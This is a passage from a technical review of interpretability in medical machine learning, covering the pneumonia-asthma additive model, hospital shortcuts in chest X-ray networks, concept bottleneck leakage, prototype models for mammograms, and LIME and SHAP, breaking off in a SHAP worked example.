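Removing asthma from the data and retraining the model carries some risk, because Caruana and colleagues warn that this can change the other curves. Wheezing is also among the 46 inputs and could take over part of asthma's effect.

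Reading the model also turned up patterns that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that early or aggressive treatment explains these too. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute. No patient had a recorded rate in that range, while 91% had a rate of 0, apparently because whoever compiled the data had entered normal rates as 0.

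### London's reply

London draws a different lesson from the case. A model trained on patients under usual care predicts outcomes under usual care, and for that purpose the low risk for asthma is correct. A hospital could use such a model to find groups who die too often despite standard treatment. Using it to decide who needs treatment is a mistake, because that is a causal question. The same problem arises with other conditions, since everyone's outcome depends partly on treatment that the data leave out. London says that with fuller treatment records, even a simple system would learn that asthma without intensive care is dangerous. London wants developers to specify the decision a model is for, test it on that decision and restrict it to that use. Readable models carry their own risk, because people who can see an association may mistake it for a cause.

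London also writes that the asthma finding led Caruana and colleagues to prefer less accurate but more transparent models. That describes their 1990s decision to use logistic regression, but not the 2015 comparison, in which the readable additive model had the highest AUC of the five models. The comparison didn't include a neural network. Caruana and colleagues say the old networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, which would put their AUC near 0.863, perhaps slightly above the additive model's. Even so, the case is poor evidence that a hospital must give up much accuracy to get a model it can edit.

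London seems right about what went wrong. People can notice that the 46 inputs include no treatments without a readable model, because a black box has the same list of inputs, provided its owner doesn't keep it secret. (Rudin points out that COMPAS, the secret reoffending score, ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and that many judges may not know this.) Anyone who saw the list and asked what would happen to these patients at home could have worked out that the whole model was unsuitable for the decision. But the project had medical experts, and in Caruana and colleagues' account it was the rule that alerted people to the problem.

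Testing the actual decision, as London recommends, could also have exposed the error. But a trial that sent low-scoring patients home would have included asthmatic patients, and some of them might have died. If asthmatic patients were a small share of the trial, their deaths might not have noticeably changed the average result. Reading a rule costs much less than running a trial and puts no patient at risk.

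However, reading a model can't show that the rest of it is correct. London's objection applies to all 56 terms, and an editor will change only those that look wrong. Asthma stood out because treatment had reversed the direction of its effect. If treatment had made a serious risk look moderate, the curve would have looked reasonable and nobody would have changed it.

### Hospital cues in chest X-rays

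Image networks have no such terms to read, so finding their flaws requires another method. A common flaw is reliance on a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana ones. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together gave these results on new patients:

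| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana (external) | 0.815 |

The network did much better on the combined X-rays than on X-rays from either hospital alone. On the combined set, a model can score well by recognising the hospital and rating every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia. Zech and colleagues found that ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on this set.

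They then tested this explanation by assembling five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varying how the cases were split between the hospitals. With equal rates at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it rose to 0.899 at the original hospitals and was 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are uncertain by almost 0.1 either way, but the score at the original hospitals was clearly inflated.

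Another network correctly identified the hospital where an image was taken for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. Heat maps showed that it used the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner to mark left and right. Cropping out the tokens wouldn't have solved the problem, because on average almost three-quarters of the regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital. A network could also distinguish images from Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken on its wards every time. The two used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with their colours inverted. Zech and colleagues discovered this only when they looked through the images by hand.

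External testing exposed this flaw, and so did separate tests at each hospital, which needed no outside data. A post-hoc tool and inspection of the raw images helped identify the cues. Nobody read the pneumonia network itself, which had almost seven million parameters.

*Stop comparing spells*, a 2026 defence of mechanistic reasoning in medicine, cites this study as a failure that readers could have predicted if the network's reasoning had been legible. It goes too far in describing the networks as "actually identifying which hospital acquired the image". The hospital cue inflated the reported accuracy more than it harmed the model. Recognising Mount Sinai can't help to rank patients within Mount Sinai, where the network still had an AUC of 0.805. In Indiana, the combined network also did no worse than networks trained on one hospital, which scored 0.725 and 0.756.

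### COVID-19 X-rays

Models for detecting COVID-19 from chest X-rays had a more extreme version of the same problem. In many early datasets, every positive image came from one source and every negative image from another, so a model could get a perfect score by telling the sources apart. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee at the University of Washington built and tested hundreds of variations of a typical published model. According to the university's Allen School (2021), accuracy stayed high on held-back images from the original dataset but fell by half on an external dataset. Models trained on a second dataset, drawn from a single region and presumably less prone to the problem, showed a similar drop.

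Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* recounts that the researchers turned to post-hoc tools only after they had seen these drops. Some saliency maps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted text, arrows or the corners of the image. To check that such features mattered, the researchers used another kind of network to make negative images look positive and vice versa, and the altered images usually fooled the original models. Swapping the written text between a positive and a negative X-ray also affected the models' performance. The researchers therefore learned from external testing that something was wrong, then used post-hoc tools followed by experiments to find out what. Janizek noted that a model may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that the problems become clear only over many.

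External testing can catch a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working at the new hospital. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, another study of COVID-19 X-rays, reported an AUC of 1.00 on familiar sources and 0.38 on unfamiliar ones, which is worse than guessing. But a model trained on Spanish images was 88% accurate on an unfamiliar American source, compared with 68% for one trained on German images. The study suggests that the Spanish and American sources shared some misleading cues. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that DeGrave's team also considered external data insufficient to ensure reliability and called for more explainability.

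Zech and colleagues describe a shortcut that could work at almost any hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube, which is easier to see than the collapse. Since other hospitals insert the same tubes, the network may pass an external test and still miss collapsed lungs in untreated emergency patients. A tester could catch this by testing the network separately on patients without tubes, but would first have to suspect that the network relies on the tube. A saliency map centred on the tube might give the tester reason to suspect this.

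Some shortcuts, though, are spread across the whole image. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) showed in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* that an X-ray's overall contrast and sharpness, which depend on the machine and its settings, can serve as a shortcut for detecting COVID-19. A map that highlights regions would be little help in spotting this kind of shortcut.

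### What the reader has to know

The asthma rule looked wrong because doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Explaining the rule also required knowing where hospitals send pneumonia patients who have asthma. A statistician who knew neither fact might have taken the rule for a discovery. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* similarly criticizes methods in which people label part of the data to find hidden subgroups, calling them slow, subjective and limited by what the researchers know.

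Reading a model for errors also takes time. Caruana and colleagues built a second additive model to predict which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days. It had more than 4,000 terms and an AUC of 0.783, level with LogitBoost. They presented the six terms that added most to the predicted risk for each of three patients, rather than trying to go through them all. This is a reasonable way to explain a prediction but a poor way to find errors like the asthma rule, which lowered predicted risk and so would not appear in such a list.

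Knowledgeable readers can also explain a strange pattern too easily. *Acinetobacter baumannii complex-caused bloodstream infection in ICU during a 12-year period* describes a model in which a high level of urea nitrogen in the blood, normally a sign of failing kidneys, appeared to protect patients, and notes that urea also depends on nutrition, stress and bleeding. This may explain the pattern, but given the asthma case, one would also want to know whether the patients with high levels had received more treatment.

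Explanations of this sort can be checked. For example, a small study gives no support to the idea that asthmatic patients survive pneumonia because of their inhaled steroids rather than intensive care. *Relationship between the Use of Inhaled Steroids for Chronic Respiratory Diseases* followed 473 pneumonia patients who had asthma or another chronic lung disease. The 109 who regularly used inhaled steroids were no less likely to die than the rest.

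### When the surprising pattern is true

In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) deliberately looked for such patterns. In pneumonia records from 1989, their additive models associated asthma with 20% lower odds of death, chronic lung disease with 18% lower odds and a history of chest pain with more than 30% lower odds. The models were about as accurate as neural networks and XGBoost, and the effects did not depend on the type of model. A black box trained on these records would presumably have learned the same associations.

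They found more examples in three sets of intensive-care records that span about three decades at one hospital. High sodium in the blood is dangerous, and the risk of death rose as expected above 145 units. But the risk began to fall at 150, and patients above 155 were less likely to die than patients at 145. Staff gave more water and electrolytes from about the level where the risk began to fall. Creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, showed a similar pattern. In the newest records, the risk peaked at a moderately high creatinine level and dropped sharply at higher levels, where the use of continuous dialysis increased.

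A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to treat first might take treatment away from the patients who benefit most. But deleting the odd part of the curve would also remove a useful clue. Lengerich and colleagues suspect that doctors wait for creatinine to reach a round number before treating aggressively, and that patients just below it would benefit from the same care. London had a similar use in mind for a model that is correct under usual care, but here people needed readable curves to find the opportunity. The explanation remains a hypothesis that a trial would have to test, since patients with very high creatinine may differ from the others in ways besides their treatment.

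Lengerich and colleagues also partly automate the reading. They use one statistical test to look for sudden jumps in each curve and another to look for changes in direction, so an expert can start with a list of suspicious points. The expert still has to work out what caused them.

### Inspecting image networks in 2026

Two recent studies of chest X-ray networks offer weaker support for inspection. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) examined a network that divides an image into small patches. Its 144 attention heads each determine how much information to take from each patch. In 123 of 200 X-rays, one head gave far more weight to the top-left corner, where hospitals often stamp text, than to the centre of the image. When they painted over the corner with realistic tissue, the head's attention to the lungs rose by about half in those 123 images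 and stayed the same in the rest.

Although this looks like a shortcut, disabling the head in a network trained to diagnose chest X-rays changed the diagnosis for 4.9% of the affected images and 5.2% of the others. Disabling three suspicious heads at once changed it for 9.8% and 11.7%. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network spreads the text signal over many components, so tests of its output can't detect the problem. A simpler explanation fits the results equally well, namely that the text hardly affected the diagnosis. The head already behaved this way in a network trained on ordinary photographs, before any training on X-rays, so it may just respond to high contrast. The painting experiment measured the head's attention and not the diagnosis, whereas DeGrave's team swapped the text and measured the effect on the predictions.

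Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether inspecting a model can catch its individual mistakes. They trained two networks on NIH images, tested them on new patients from NIH, Stanford and Hanoi, and collected 303,768 decisions from each network. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false alarms. For each flagged finding, they calculated how strongly the saliency map concentrated on the chest, on the theory that a map concentrated elsewhere signals an error.

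For the better network, this measure separated correct flags from false alarms with an AUC of 0.48 at NIH, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi, the only site where it did better than chance. The network's confidence, measured by how far its score was above the cut-off, did better at all three sites, with AUCs of 0.65, 0.61 and 0.69. In Hanoi, keeping only the more confident half of the flags reduced the share of false alarms from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the most chest-centred maps reduced it to 50%. A radiologist might see more in a map than this formula measures, but the formula is a fair test of the idea that a sound decision comes with a sensible-looking map.

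Ordinary testing revealed a serious defect in the same study. At Stanford, the better network still ranked patients well for fluid in the lungs, with an AUC above 0.82, but the cut-off chosen at NIH was far too high. At that cut-off, the network flagged only about one of the 121 X-rays that showed the condition.

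## Concept and prototype models for medical images

Image networks have no equivalent of the asthma term that a person could read or delete, so advocates of readable models want to add a readable step between the pixels and the diagnosis. Concept models score concepts such as "bone spurs", then compute the diagnosis from those scores. Prototype models compare parts of the image with parts of earlier images. Both have what Grote calls moderate interpretability, since a neural network still processes the pixels.

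### From pixels to concepts

A *concept bottleneck model* has two stages, which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write as

predicted diagnosis = f(g(x))

Here x is the image, and g is a neural network that turns it into a short list of scores, one per concept. The second stage, f, turns the list into a diagnosis and never receives the image, so in principle it can use only the concepts. To build such a model, a developer can take an ordinary image network, resize one layer to have one unit per concept, and train each unit to match experts' ratings of its concept. The experts rate only the training images, because the trained network produces the scores itself.

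Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training the two stages:

- *Independent*: g learns to predict the experts' ratings from the images, and f learns to predict the diagnosis from the experts' ratings. Only when the model is in use does f receive g's scores instead.
- *Sequential*: g learns first, in the same way. Then f learns from g's scores, so it can adjust to g's typical errors.
- *Joint*: both learn at once, and the computer minimises (error in the diagnosis) + λ × (error in the concepts).

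Joint training is effectively the same as sequential training when λ is very large, and it produces an ordinary black box with meaningless labels on its concept layer when λ is zero.

The design also lets a clinician correct the model. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact, she can change its score, and f recomputes the diagnosis. She can also vary the scores to see which concepts the diagnosis depends on. These experiments show only how the model behaves. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might predict arthritis well without causing it. Lowering the swelling score would then lower the predicted severity, though reducing the real swelling would not cure the arthritis.

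### The knee X-rays

Koh and colleagues tested this on 36,369 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative study. The models predicted a severity grade from 0 to 3 using ten concepts, including bone spurs, calcification and narrowing of the joint space. The root mean square error, which is roughly the typical distance from the radiologists' grade with large misses counting extra, was 0.418 for sequential and joint training, 0.435 for independent training and 0.441 for an ordinary network. Using concepts therefore did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model matched the ordinary network with only about a quarter of the training data. On a second task, identifying 200 species of bird from photographs, the concept models were less accurate. The best one got 19.9% of the birds wrong, against 17.5% for the ordinary network.

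Correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Koh and colleagues made these corrections by replacing the model's scores with the experts' stored ratings. No clinician took part, so the result shows what accurate corrections would achieve. The effect also depended on how the model was trained. In a joint model with λ set to 0.01, correcting the concepts made the predictions slightly worse.

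(Post-hoc methods such as TCAV look for concepts inside a finished network instead. When Koh and colleagues tried something similar on their ordinary network, the average error in the concepts was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the concept models.)

Knee arthritis is a favourable case, because radiologists use these same concepts when they assign the grade. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) predicted the grade directly from the experts' ratings of all ten concepts and got an error of only 0.16. The complete models had errors of 0.42 to 0.44, so most of their error came from recognising the concepts rather than combining them. In breast cancer, by contrast, a biopsy determines whether a mass is malignant, and no list of visible features is guaranteed to include everything in the image that bears on the result.

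### Accuracy in recent work

The knee result is not typical. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) says that the design often makes models less accurate than ordinary networks. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), whose tests include photographs of skin lesions, found that accuracy always rose when each explanation could use more concepts. A dermatologist who wants a short explanation therefore has to accept more errors.

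Part of the difficulty is getting the labels. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) notes that concept ratings from radiologists are expensive and hard to obtain at scale. Developers have tried asking a language model to suggest concepts, with uneven results. For skin lesions, *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* reports suggestions such as "warm to the touch", which no photograph can show, and "medical report".

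Other developers train the readable part to imitate a black box. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* recommends this for the step from concepts to answer, to recover some of the lost accuracy. *AnyBottle* (2026) also uses a black box as the teacher, and warns that if the teacher relies on a shortcut, a faithful concept layer may reproduce the shortcut without exposing it. A hospital that wanted concepts to protect against shortcuts would gain little from such a model.

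Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, tie each concept to a visible region of a medical image so that a user can check where the evidence for it came from. They report accuracy comparable to that of standard concept bottleneck models. This result is encouraging for anyone who has already decided to use concepts, but it doesn't show that the models are as accurate as a black box.

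### How information leaks through a score

Concept models have a second problem, which can make them look more accurate than their concepts justify. In an invented example, a radiologist has judged the margin of a breast mass irregular in 200 patients' mammograms, and a concept model scores all 200 above 0.5 for "irregular margin". By the usual standard, the model has made no mistakes. But 30 of the 100 patients who score about 0.62 have cancer, compared with 70 of the other 100, who score about 0.91.

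If the second stage receives only the word "irregular", it has to give all 200 patients the same risk, 50%. If it receives the scores, it can give one patient a risk of 30% and another a risk of 70%. This is more accurate, but the label "irregular margin" can't explain the difference, because it applies to everybody in the group. Perhaps the network gives higher scores to images with dense tissue, or to images from a hospital that treats more cancer. It may also have detected *how* irregular each margin is, which would be useful to a doctor but is lost in a yes-or-no label. A doctor can't tell from the scores alone which of these explanations is right.

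*Leakage* is information about the answer that concept scores carry but that isn't part of the concepts they name. It can also make a prediction worse when someone correctly changes a score. Suppose the radiologist confirms that a mass with a score of 0.62 has an irregular margin, so the software sets the score to 1. The predicted risk jumps to 70% or more, although only 30% of the patients with the original score have cancer.

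Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose a measure:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the uncertainty that remains about the diagnosis y, c is the experts' ratings, and ĉ is the model's scores. In the example, knowing that the margin is irregular leaves an even chance of cancer, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the score as well leaves 0.88 bits, so the leakage is 0.12 bits. In practice, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier on the ratings and another on the ratings plus the scores, then compare how well they predict the diagnosis. They tested the measure mainly on artificial data, where it usually rose and fell with the leakage they had built in. A few estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity.

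### Three experiments

Margeloiu and colleagues trained knee models that had only one concept each. The errors below show the range across the ten concepts, next to the error with all ten at once:

| How the grade was predicted | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
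| Experts' own ratings | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

A jointly trained model with one concept did almost as well as one with all ten, and much better than is possible from an expert's rating of that concept alone. The single unit had learned general information about the severity of the arthritis, not just the concept it was named for. The other two methods stayed fairly close to what the experts' ratings allowed.

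Margeloiu and colleagues also made saliency maps for the bird concepts. The maps for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird, and those for "leg color" missed the leg. The researchers concede that saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept models, so the maps are weaker evidence than the table.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage occurs with sequential training as well as joint training. Their task was to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no" and a model given only those values could do no better than guess. The second stage still got 69% right. A concept score depends on how far an image lies from the network's dividing line for that concept, and different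 digits lie at different distances. The scores therefore contain a rough description of the image, even though they were not trained to help tell odd digits from even ones.

This affects what doctors can learn from such a model. Mahinpei and colleagues point out that even if a score for "increased tremors" predicts Parkinson's disease well, increased tremors themselves may not.

Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer depended on three concepts, but the model had labels for only two. Predicting the answer from the true values of those two gives an AUC of 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999 by encoding information about the missing concept in its two concept scores.

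Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured what this does to the concepts themselves. They call a model *soft* if its second stage receives the scores and *hard* if it receives only yes or no. On the bird photographs, with 112 concepts, they found:

| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint training, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
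| Soft, joint training, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, each concept predicted in light of the earlier ones | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The second model identifies the species correctly for four birds in five but gets all 112 concepts right for only 0.1% of birds. That figure sounds worse than it is, because a single mistake counts as a failure. With the same setting and the same birds, Koh and colleagues' model got about 97% of individual concepts right on average, or three to four mistakes per bird. Their sequentially trained model had almost the same average, but the sequential model that Havasi and colleagues trained described 46% of birds perfectly. Average concept accuracy can therefore hide a large difference between models.

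The effect was milder on hospital data. Havasi and colleagues used records from 17,289 patients to predict an early-warning score, which adds points for abnormal vital signs, such as 3 for very low blood pressure. When they reduced λ from 1 to 0.01, the model predicted every concept correctly in 32.1% of cases, down from 38.7%, while the accuracy of the predicted score stayed at about 48%.

### Repairs

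The simplest fix is to round the scores, so that 0.62 and 0.91 both become "yes". *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts had nothing to do with the answer. A model using unrounded scores was still highly accurate, and rounding lowered its accuracy to about 50%, as expected with irrelevant concepts. Rounding doesn't fully solve the problem, though, since Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together describe an image better than one might expect.

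Rounding can also reduce accuracy, as the table of birds shows. Havasi and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by predicting the concepts one after another, using the earlier predictions to make each new one. The model can then learn, for example, that an animal with scales doesn't have fur. On the hospital data, this version beat all the soft models on both the concepts and the final score. But the concept lists in both datasets contained everything in the input that was relevant to the answer.

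When the list of concepts is incomplete, Havasi and colleagues add a *side channel*, a set of extra unnamed features that the second stage may use. They also estimate a completeness score, the share of the available information about the answer that the named concepts carry. A score of 1 means the named concepts are enough. A user can see how much the model relies on the unnamed features and can switch them off, with some loss of accuracy. This seems more transparent than leakage because it separates what the named concepts explain from what they don't.

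Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is desirable. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and a model limited to an incomplete list will be inaccurate. In a bird identification test, a model without leakage that used 22 of the bird concepts identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with the same 22 concepts and 500 unnamed units identified 73.3%, and its concept scores were about as accurate. Correcting its concepts also improved its answers, once training penalized wrong answers given when all the concepts had their true values. Without that penalty, models of this kind could become almost impossible to correct.

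Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs that each model weighted most heavily for each species. The two models shared 4.3 of the five on average, almost as many as the 4.5 shared by two training runs of the model without leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore concludes that the leaky model uses the concepts in much the same way, and sees little reason to prefer a less accurate model whose explanations are no more complete.

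That is persuasive for birds. In a hospital, the gain of 26 percentage points would come with 500 unnamed units, and a shortcut could easily go unnoticed among them. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern but sets them aside as a general problem of neural networks. Hospitals can't set them aside if they are buying a concept model because they fear shortcuts.

Leakage varies with a model's design. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured it as how much more information the predicted concepts carry about the answer than their true values do. Leakage was 0.052 for the standard design, 0.098 for a design that represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score, and 0.108 for a probabilistic version. A fourth design had a nearly perfect 0.002, but only because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. A low leakage figure is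 therefore of little use unless the concepts also determine the answer.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a test that is easier to interpret. The test makes the concept labels useless by shuffling them among the training images, then retrains the model. A model that works through its concepts should then do no better than chance, which is 10% for a set of photographs in ten classes. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, but a competing model that predicts from continuous concept scores leaked strongly. Developers of medical models could run the same test without any new labels.

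### Comparing a mass with earlier cases

A prototype model explains its predictions by example. In *IAIA-BL* (2021), Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, including Cynthia Rudin, built one for breast masses that a radiologist has already found on a mammogram. It classifies the margin of the mass as circumscribed (sharply defined), indistinct, or spiculated (with thin spikes radiating from it). It then uses its scores for these three types to estimate the probability of cancer.

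A neural network first turns the image into a grid of 14 by 14 cells, each described by 512 numbers. The model also stores 11 prototypes, which are cells from training images that represent typical margins, for example four for spiculated ones. It compares each cell with each prototype:

similarity = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

Here d is the squared distance between the two lists of numbers, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The closer the match, the higher the similarity. For each prototype, the model averages the nine best-matching cells, and a weighted sum of these averages gives the margin scores. The last step is short enough to print:

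malignancy score = −16 × circumscribed − 10 × indistinct + 6 × spiculated

A further formula turns this into a probability of cancer. An increase of 10 in the spiculated score multiplies the odds of cancer by about 1.8. The weights rank spiculated margins as the most worrying and circumscribed margins as the least, which makes medical sense. The radiologist sees the matching part of the mammogram, the prototype it resembles and the score.

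On 78 test images, the interpretable model classified margins with an AUC of 0.951, compared with 0.947 for a black-box network. On 75 images, it predicted cancer with an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.87 for the black box and 0.91 for radiologists, who had more information than the model. With so few images, the model's AUC is uncertain by about 0.1 either way, so the test can't show whether making the model interpretable reduced its accuracy. The test set was also easier than clinical practice, since Barnett and colleagues left out 620 of their 1,136 images, mostly because other tissue obscured the margin.

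The prototypes helped the developers find a fault. Their first model, which used an existing prototype design, had high accuracy in validation, but its maps showed that it relied on medically irrelevant parts of the image. They then had a radiologist mark the relevant part of the margin in 30 images and penalised the model for matches elsewhere. In the final model, 94% of the most strongly matching area lay within the mass, compared with 51% for the existing design. Only 41% lay on the part of the margin that the radiologist had marked, though this was still well above the existing design's 24%.

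Barnett and colleagues also trained the cancer step after the margin step, so that information about cancer could not distort the margin scores. This prevents the leakage that joint training causes. But the margin scores are still continuous, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that continuous scores can leak information even after separate training.

### When the model's "similar" isn't ours

The explanation "this part looks like that one" persuades people only if they can see the resemblance. The model measures resemblance as a distance between lists of numbers, and two patches can be close by that measure but look different to a person. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of prototype models, gives the example of a bird classifier that reported similarity scores of 0.960 to 0.993 for matches that people may not find similar at all. The review describes the problem as unsolved.

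*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) reports a study in which people compared 1,156 pairs of matches and decided which match in each pair looked more alike. All but one of the other methods did worse than ProtoPNet, the original design that Barnett and colleagues built on. Later work on these models had evidently not made their comparisons easier for people to accept.

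The highlighted region can also mislead. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023) describes how the software enlarges the coarse grid of similarities to the size of the image and draws a box around the highest values. But each cell's value also depends on pixels well outside the square that the cell covers. A radiologist may look at the boxed part of the margin and agree that it is spiculated, even though something outside the box contributed to the match.

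None of these studies of similarity used mammograms. Radiologists might agree with IAIA-BL's matches more often than the public agrees with a bird classifier's, but finding out would require asking them. A match can also be hard to judge when the prototype and the new mass share several properties, because the picture doesn't show whether the model matched the spikes, the brightness or the texture.

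### Which part people can read

In both kinds of model, people can read the last step. The weights in IAIA-BL are as easy to follow as a point score, and so is a concept model whose second stage is a short sum. Koh and colleagues' knee model is harder to follow because its second stage is a small neural network. But the network that produces the concept scores or similarities is still a black box by Rudin's own definition, so the term "inherently interpretable" is accurate only for the last step.

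*Certified, Not Explained* (2026) presents a model that computes a malignancy score only from the probabilities of six concepts, each drawing on its own group of 64 channels in the network. The paper guarantees what the output can depend on, but is unusually careful to state that this doesn't make the output plausible.

Advocates can reply that people don't need to understand the first stage, because they can check each of its results against experts' labels. *Automatic Grading of Individual Knee Osteoarthritis Features in Plain Radiographs* (2019) did this for six features of the knee, including bone spurs and joint-space narrowing. Agreement with the expert grades ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 on kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The share of exactly correct grades, averaged so that rare grades count as much as common ones, ranged from 65% to 83%.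 A hospital could use such figures to decide which features to trust and which to have a radiologist check.

This is a good reply, and it applies to individual patients too. A radiologist can see whether a mass has a spiculated margin, but she has to wait for the biopsy to learn whether it is malignant. If the model has scored the margin wrongly, she can disregard or correct the prediction. She couldn't check a bare probability of cancer in this way. The seizure score works similarly, except that a neurologist rather than a network identifies the patterns, and its users don't demand an explanation of how the neurologist recognises each one.

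But checking the concepts doesn't detect leakage. Both 0.62 and 0.91 are correct scores for an irregular margin, and Espinosa Zarlenga's leaky model had concept scores about as accurate as those of the model without leakage. Developers need a separate test for leakage, such as shuffling the labels, or a design in which little can leak. Checking concepts against labels is also a form of validation, and like other validation it can miss a shortcut that the test images share with the training images, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. If a network recognises "collapsed lung" by the chest tube, its score will agree with the experts' labels wherever doctors have already inserted one. The radiologist could catch the error in an untreated patient if she looks at the lung herself before accepting the score.

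## Explanations added to a black box

A hospital that already has an accurate black box may prefer to keep it and add a post-hoc explanation. The review *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* lists SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM as the most common tools for this in medicine. All three trace a prediction back to parts of the input.

### Fitting a simple model near one patient

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME builds a small *surrogate*, a readable model that imitates the black box, but the surrogate only has to match the black box for inputs that resemble one patient. Suppose a black box predicts that a patient has flu. LIME makes many altered copies of the patient's record, each with some findings removed at random, and runs the black box on every copy. It then looks for the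 surrogate g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here x is the patient's real record, z is an altered copy, and f is the black box. D measures how far the copy is from the real record, π gives closer copies more weight, and σ sets how quickly that weight falls with distance. Ω penalises complicated surrogates, and Ribeiro and colleagues use it to forbid sums with more than a fixed number of terms. The result is a short list in which sneezing and headache might count towards flu while the absence of fatigue counts against it.

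Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a program that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The program got 94% of held-back posts right, but LIME's explanation of how it classified one post listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The program had learned a shortcut that also worked on the held-back posts, so its accuracy on them did not reveal the problem.

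LIME can explain a prediction only in terms of the pieces of the input it removes, which for images are patches that it greys out. If a network labels a photograph "retro" because the whole picture is sepia, no patch explains the label, and the same would be true of an X-ray network that relied on overall contrast. The black box's output may also vary too irregularly among cases similar to a patient's for any short sum to fit. LIME can measure how well the surrogate fits, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing this to the user.

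### Dividing up a prediction

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly among players. The players are the inputs, and the payoff is the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction. Input i receives

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

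M is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the model's average prediction for patients who match this one on the inputs in S. The formula amounts to revealing the patient's inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much each one changes the prediction.

Two inputs can come in only two orders, which makes the calculation short. Take an invented model that predicts the risk of death from age and heart rate:

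| | Normal heart rate | Fast heart rate |
|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 2% | 10% |
| 65 or over | 6% | 30% |

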